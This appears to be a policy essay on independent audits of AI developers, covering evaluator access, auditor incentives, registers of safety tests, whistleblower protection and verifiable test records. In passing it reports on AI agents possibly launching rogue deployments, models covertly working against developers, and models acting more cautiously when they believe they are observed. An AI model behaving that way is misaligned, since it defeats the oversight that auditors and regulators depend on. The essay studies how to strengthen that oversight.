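Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR published a public report on 19 May. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments,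 but not the means to make them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions after hearing their comments. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on arrangements that had required it to submit some reports for approval. But in June METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

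#### Silent exits and redactions

METR let companies withdraw from the project without public notice until they approved the disclosure of their information. A company could therefore have read a damning private report and withdrawn without the public ever learning that it had taken part. This is worse than an ordinary refusal to answer, because readers can't infer anything from a withdrawal they don't know about. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and could fix this by naming the participants at the start.

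Companies could also redact or anonymise any of their unpublished information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Even if METR judged relevance correctly each time, a reader with a different question, such as which company monitors its agents worst, can't tell whether a redaction removed the answer.

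METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits.

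METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, so fees can't explain this caution. But companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, and access is much harder for an evaluator to turn down than payment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko (2026) reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

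The contracts proved harder to agree on. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Thieves can also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, according to METR's *Updates*, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

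#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic reached an agreement with METR later in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Reuters, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. This clearly improves on the spring project, in which companies could remove details without readers knowing.

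METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval before publishing.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it is in the lowest tier. The outsider with the most relevant expertise for a decision about a biology classifier therefore has the weakest rights. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Until then, a reader who sees no criticism from SecureBio won't know whether it had none or couldn't publish it.

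#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
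| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

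According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access", which could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible researchers. The Apollo and METR projects could uncover problems that no test of a public product would find. But thezvi points out that none of the four firms has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

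Critics argued that the agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

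Under the rule about interviews, if an engineer tells Apollo that staff abandoned a test after bad early results, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that information is missing because OpenAI chose not to confirm it. They could judge that refusal as they would any other, but without knowing what the engineer had said.

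#### Money and familiarity

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

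Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it. Faculty would not meet the funding requirement. Its findings may still be correct, but a regulator should give more weight to those that another body can reproduce than to Faculty's general assurances.

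Working inside a company also puts social pressure on auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also warned that auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and end up finding it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Rotating auditors would help, but it would also remove people who have learned where to look.

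Models may also behave differently with insiders. In August Transluce reported that models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator using a company laptop and an employee's account should still repeat important tests under an ordinary customer's identity, because the answers customers get are the ones that matter for the biology classifier.

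### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many of them had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 plants, a randomly chosen group kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

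Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

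The same auditors reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. But the experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show, for instance, how much random assignment would have achieved if the factories had still paid for the audits.

#### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million, a fund that paid for two a year at each of six developers would need $12 million a year, which could come from a compulsory levy on the developers. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so money would probably not be the main obstacle even if the true cost were several times higher.

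Repeat checks can also be used in AI audits, provided auditors have measured something that others can measure again. A second team can run the biology classifier on the same 1,000 requests and compare the miss rates. It can't repeat a judgement about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, and there is no agreed legal limit to compare that judgement with. Auditors in Gujarat measured chemicals against numerical standards, but AI regulators would have to decide what miss rate is too high before auditors could do the same.

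Random assignment is much harder because AI has so few qualified auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six outside evaluators for this work. Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, Faculty's parent has a business relationship with Anthropic, and SecureBio specialises in biology. That leaves METR, Apollo and Transluce for a general audit. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. With METR at Anthropic, a random draw for OpenAI would then include only Apollo and Transluce.

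Chiodo adds that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few small nonprofits can manage. For now, a government could let a developer keep its auditor and randomly choose which of the auditor's results a second team repeats. That would give auditors a reason to be accurate without requiring dozens of auditors.

Gujarat's factories influenced auditors through fees, and the experiment removed that influence. AI developers can also influence auditors by controlling their access, which affects even METR, an evaluator that takes no fee. A central fund would therefore remove only part of developers' influence unless auditors also had a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

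### A market for auditors

Competition might produce more auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that governments set the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve and license private organisations to verify them. Developers who choose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits, much as in the 2025 drafts of California's SB 813. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which the private regulators could also impose penalties.

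In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl calls the idea of such audits "catastrophically flawed". He argues that developers will prefer auditors who are quick, cheap and undemanding, so an auditor who does more than the minimum will lose business. He compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if an agency wouldn't give the top rating.

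A developer that can shop around for an auditor is much more likely to get an unsafe system passed, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of four auditors has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe classifier. A developer that tries them one after another has about a 59% chance of getting a pass. If the government assigns a single auditor and doesn't allow a second attempt, the chance stays at 20%.

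Proponents rely on licensing to prevent this race to the bottom. The government would define success, and an organisation that failed to ensure it could lose its licence. Proponents also expect competing auditors to develop better ways of measuring safety. Freedman argues that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices of politics. Scholl doubts this, pointing out that good evidence about vaccine safety hasn't kept vaccines out of politics.

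The threat to revoke an auditor's licence is credible when failures soon become visible. If an auditor approves a classifier that lets through thousands of abusive messages, the government will hear about it. But an auditor could approve inadequate biology classifiers for ten years without an attack, and look just as good as a careful competitor. Scholl makes a similar point about the rating agencies, whose penalties came about a decade late and were never large enough to threaten their survival. To catch bad audits before anyone was hurt, the government would have to repeat the tests.

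Scholl considers random assignment as a remedy but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems too strong, since auditors could still compete for a larger share of assignments by reporting results that hold up when others repeat them, or by finding serious flaws that others missed. They would only stop competing for a developer's approval. The scoring would need care, because rewarding every flaw would produce long lists of trivial ones.

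Scholl's objection is strongest against a voluntary system in which developers choose and pay their verifiers, and weaker against compulsory audits in which auditors are assigned and a regulator checks their work. Illinois's yearly audits, due from 2028, will at least create steady demand for audits. They will also make it more important to settle who chooses the auditor, because a company legally required to buy an audit has a strong incentive to look for a lenient one.

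### The British committee's proposal for legal access

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee recommended giving a regulator the powers that voluntary evaluators lack. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI, the British testing body, depends on developers' cooperation, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights had pointed out in September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that it had no statutory power.

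Developers told the business committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the evidence also showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

It proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could make developers submit their safety claims to outside checks. The regulator could also halt dangerous training runs or tests, postpone or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control.

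Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. This division is sensible because a developer may speak more openly to AISI researchers who can't fine it, while the regulator can demand whatever the developer won't volunteer. But it would work only if AISI could pass what it learned to the regulator, and companies that know this may become more guarded with AISI too.

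For the biology classifier, the regulator could order an independent test of the miss rate and suspend the looser version if the developer refused. The developer would lose the product it wants to sell by refusing. The committee also wants safeguards to apply during development, which would cover risks from unreleased models.

A British regulator would have less power over training that an American company carries out at home. It could restrict the company's services in Britain, but a large developer might give up the British market rather than disclose its most valuable secrets. If Britain and other governments agreed to recognise each other's audits, a developer would have more to lose by refusing one, and scarce auditors would not have to do the same work twice.

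The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement of this kind. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Amodei, who might have been expected to oppose the general idea, has also included auditing and independent evaluators in his principles for AI legislation. But the dispute over contracts in October suggests that the details of access and publication will be harder to settle.

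## Complete files, protected staff and the right to challenge

A regulator with a legal right to see a developer's files still has to know what to ask for. If the developer of the biology classifier ran five tests and sent her one result, she can't request the other four until she learns they exist. She could find out from a register that the developer had to fill in before testing, or from an employee who worked on the tests.

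### Notice of studies before they begin

European food law uses a register of studies. A company that wants approval for a new food supplies its own safety studies, and its application would look better without the bad ones. Regulation 2019/1381 therefore added Article 32b to the EU's general food law. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a company that carries out or commissions a study to support an application to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) "without delay". The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA and name the client, so a company can hide a study it commissioned from an EU laboratory only if the laboratory also fails to notify EFSA.

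EFSA compares these notices with the application. Without a valid justification, it won't accept an application that relies on a study that wasn't notified or leaves out one that was. The company can supply what was missing and apply again, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts checking the new application. This works better than an adverse inference in one respect, because EFSA gets the missing study instead of having to guess its results.

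Article 32c adds a step for renewals, which are the closest thing in food law to a reassessment. The company must tell EFSA which studies it plans to do and how. EFSA invites comments from the public and interested groups on the plans, including the study designs, and then advises the company. Critics can therefore point out a bad design while the company can still change it.

#### The first terminated applications

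NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023), a guest article, counted 51 new applications for novel foods since the rule took effect in March 2021. EFSA had checked 19 of them and terminated ten, all for breaking the notification rules. Those ten included 74 studies covered by the rule, of which only five had been properly notified.

Most of the breaches look like poor paperwork. Companies notified 71% of the studies late and 22% not at all. They had generally handled toxicology and human safety studies correctly, and most of the problems involved tests of a food's composition or stability. Only one of the ten applications left out a study that EFSA already knew about, the kind of omission a register is best at exposing.

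These figures show that EFSA enforces the rule, but not that the rule has uncovered hidden dangers. The rule's main benefit would be hard to see in any case, since a company that reports a bad result only because EFSA already knows about the study looks the same as one that would have reported it anyway.

A six-month delay is tolerable for novel foods because it adds only about a fifth to the approval time. Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*, found that applications took 2.56 years on average from submission to publication. The same proportion of a 60-day AI review would be 12 days. An AI regulator who copied the six-month delay could keep nurses waiting half a year because someone filed a form late. The regulator should use a short delay for late notices and a longer one for missing results.

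#### An equivalent for safeguard tests

| Step | EU food rule | Equivalent for the biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Company notifies the title, scope, laboratory and dates | Developer also registers the classifier version, the number and kinds of requests, and the pass mark |
| Second notice | EU laboratories notify the same study | Hired testers register their work; software logs in-house tests automatically |
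| Application | Company includes every notified study or justifies its absence | Developer reports every registered test, including abandoned ones |
| Unexplained gap | EFSA waits six months after the company fills it | Strict classifier stays, and the review starts after a fixed delay |
| Planned tests for a reassessment | Public and interested groups comment | Biologists and security researchers comment before testing begins |

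The second notice is the hardest step to copy. AI developers can run safeguard tests entirely in-house, so there may be no outside laboratory to report a test the developer left out. Automatic logs would help if the regulator could inspect them.

A developer could also lawfully defeat the purpose of a rule modelled on the food rule, which covers only studies meant to support an application. It could try five versions of a test as informal experiments, find one that the classifier passes, and register only that one, so the register would show one test and one pass. An AI rule should therefore cover every run of a candidate classifier on a set of dangerous requests, whatever the developer's purpose.

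A register cannot make a developer run a test it would rather avoid. In food law, Article 32d partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission ask EFSA to commission its own studies in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results. An AI regulator should be able to commission studies routinely, since running a classifier on a few hundred requests costs little.

### AI proposals for registration and reporting

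*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register four things before deciding on deployment: the categories of harm, the failure rates that the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the criteria for the decision. Registering the failure rates is especially useful. A developer that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss from a classifier with a 2% miss rate needs to test at least 149 dangerous requests. With 50, it would see no misses 36% of the time. A developer that has registered 2% as its target can't run 50 requests and decide afterwards that they were enough.

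*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives a worked example of registration. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing AI models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their full protocol, then applied it to six models released later. The main analysis used the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, so they couldn't pick the most favourable of the six.

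The biology developer could likewise register a test before training its next classifier. But because it controls the training, it could train the classifier to pass that test. An independent body would have to keep the test's requests secret, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends.

A common reporting standard makes the tests that developers disclose easier to judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would state which model version they tested, which safeguards were on, how many times they ran the test, and what results would have changed their conclusion. A reader could then see, for example, that a model had scored low only because its safeguards blocked its answers. However, STREAM's checklist has no question about omitted tests, so a developer could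 complete it perfectly for one favourable test.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for both registration and reporting. Two of them work at the EU's AI Office, which receives developers' Model Reports. Registration still seems to be very rare. According to Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked for registrations among 635 benchmarks and found none. The pitch's writer has an interest in showing that people need the tool, and benchmarks aren't safeguard tests, but a count of zero would be hard to exaggerate.

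### Signed statements of completeness

A regulator could also require a named manager to sign a statement that the file contains every relevant result. A manager who signs knowing that a result is missing makes a false statement, which the law can punish more easily than an omission. The requirement also gives the manager a reason to ask colleagues what they have left out.

The penalty matters much less if nobody can check the statement. If a regulator discovers 5% of false statements and imposes California's maximum penalty of $1 million for each, a false statement costs the developer $50,000 on average. If a register raises the discovery rate to 50%, the average rises to $500,000.

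The manager's signed statement that the file is complete should list any tests the company abandoned or distrusts, with reasons. Otherwise, if engineers consider four failed tests badly designed, the manager can leave them out and still honestly sign that the file contains all "relevant" or "valid" results. The statement should also describe how the company searched for incidents, because a company that hasn't looked can truthfully say that it knows of none.

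A developer can also hand over all its records but provide little evidence because it kept so few. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If the biology developer deletes its logs every month, it can truthfully certify in December that it has supplied all the logs it has. A duty to keep logs, test results and old classifier versions until the next reassessment would prevent this.

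### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees may know about unregistered tests and unrecorded warnings. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to protect people who speak up. As Sherry reported in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they wanted companies to end agreements that bar criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after internal channels fail.

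The law now covers part of this. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to act. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches.

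An engineer who only thinks a classifier test was badly designed may not meet California's conditions for protection. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits outside evaluators such as METR, even though they may be the people asking the questions.

#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

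OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR had hired Greenblatt, an outside researcher, to help analyse logs of the attack. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

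The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissals were discouraging open discussion.

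OpenAI says all three researchers broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside group. It says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also says it had no problem with Wang's access in itself. Its statement of 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and says it agrees with the letter about keeping models open to monitoring.

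Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reason to investigate leaks of its designs, and disappearing messages make that harder. But OpenAI said it withheld details because it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a weak reason for not giving them to the employees themselves. Balesni had publicly invited the company to write to those employees. Legal caution may be the real explanation.

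The dismissals, even if justified, could reduce the evidence available to reviewers. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is involved in the dispute, but the fear is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which contacts were forbidden will sensibly avoid all of them. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help companies protect their designs. An independent person could examine OpenAI's evidence in confidence and say whether it supports its stated reasons for the dismissals.

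A regulator should also protect any employee who answers a reviewer's questions, even if the employee doesn't suspect a crime or a catastrophe. A developer could still limit what staff can reveal by letting only two managers see the failed tests. Employees can also be mistaken or know only some of the facts, so the regulator should use what they report mainly to decide which documents to demand or tests to repeat.

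Ezell and Bucknall also list other options, including limits on confidentiality protections and wider legal privileges. A privilege could keep some internal safety discussions out of lawsuits, which would give engineers less reason to avoid writing down their doubts, but it shouldn't keep those discussions from the regulator.

### Challenging the developer's case

The biology classifier protects possible future victims, who can't argue for keeping it. The regulator could therefore appoint a critic to build the strongest case that the looser version is unsafe, which would help correct a one-sided record.

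*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a method for outside review. Two reviewers each took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument, listed the ways its steps might fail, and then criticised each other's work. The team also developed three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion, and worked out its own routes to severe harm. In one, staff rely on AI so heavily that safety systems weaken, and a later model exploits this. A formal weighing of the evidence helped the reviewers think, but they couldn't use its results directly.

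For the biology classifier, a counter-case might be that attackers will split one dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones, a tactic the developer never tested. The developer would then have to run the test, change the classifier or explain why the risk is acceptable.

A developer that appoints its own critic can choose a lenient one, give her two days and show her only the finished report. The regulator should therefore appoint the critic and give her the register of tests, enough time, and the right to request a few new tests. A hospital should also be able to challenge the case for keeping the classifier, since a record can also make a restriction's benefits look larger than they are.

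#### Dissent and outside comment

Specialists inside an organisation often have doubts that don't appear in its conclusion. EFSA must publish minority opinions alongside its scientific opinions. If it can't resolve a disagreement with another scientific body, the two must publish a joint report explaining the disputed points, the uncertainties and why their conclusions differ. McCaslin and colleagues similarly propose that developers report notable disagreements over test results and state how long people had to interpret the results before release.

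A company can avoid publishing dissent by discussing the hard questions aloud and recording only the final agreement. This would be harder if each adviser had to write down a risk estimate before the meeting.

Outside comment can fill other gaps. EFSA publishes the non-confidential version of an application and asks whether anyone has further relevant data or studies. A university laboratory could respond to a similar invitation by submitting its own measurement of the biology classifier's miss rate. Comment is almost useless if the developer asks for it after the decision, or publishes its rules but not its results.

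#### Written reasons and appeals

The regulator should give written reasons for any decision to loosen the classifier. They should name the evidence she relied on, the evidence that was missing, her answers to the critic's main objections, and the result that would make her restore the stricter version. Critics can then challenge a particular step in her reasoning. The Commerce Department gave outsiders very little of this information when it lifted its order on Fable 5.

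Written reasons can still leave out the deciding factor, such as a company's wish to match a competitor. Fixed headings make this omission harder, especially if one covers commercial and political pressure.

If only the developer can appeal, the regulator will face appeals when she keeps a restriction but never when she lifts one, and she may start lifting restrictions to avoid them. The critic should therefore have a right to ask for reconsideration before the looser classifier reaches users. A short deadline would keep this from causing more delay.

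### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

Food law lets companies keep some information secret if they show that disclosure could significantly harm their interests, but details of the production process lose this protection if they are relevant to the safety assessment. A company must mark every place where it has removed information from the public version of its file. METR's report on four AI companies did not always mark such removals. EFSA must give reasons for its decision on each request for secrecy, and the company can challenge that decision in court.

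Some AI safety evidence, such as the requests that got past the biology classifier, would help attackers if the developer published it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the public report. The developer could publish the miss rate and the number of requests, and the institute could confirm that the requests were realistic. But a developer might ask the institute to confirm only that the arithmetic is right, so the regulator should decide which questions the institute must answer in its statement.

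Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes a way for outsiders to check such tests later. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, objects that users have no way to confirm that the model they are using is the one that the developer tested. The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash for each released version of the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.
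2. The developer runs its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the operator from tampering. The environment records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer places a copy of the tested system in escrow and commits in advance to the conditions for releasing it, for example once public models are at least as dangerous on every risk that developers track. Outsiders can then compare the hashes and replay the tests.

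Tang adds that cryptographic proofs could show before then that a particular model produced particular outputs, without revealing its weights.

This would make it much harder to falsify a transcript or to test one version and release another. For the biology classifier, the hash would have to cover both the classifier and the model, because the developer can change one without the other. However, full replay might come years after the reassessment, and replaying a badly designed test only reproduces its result. A developer could also record five test sessions this way and submit only the best, unless it had to register each session before starting it.
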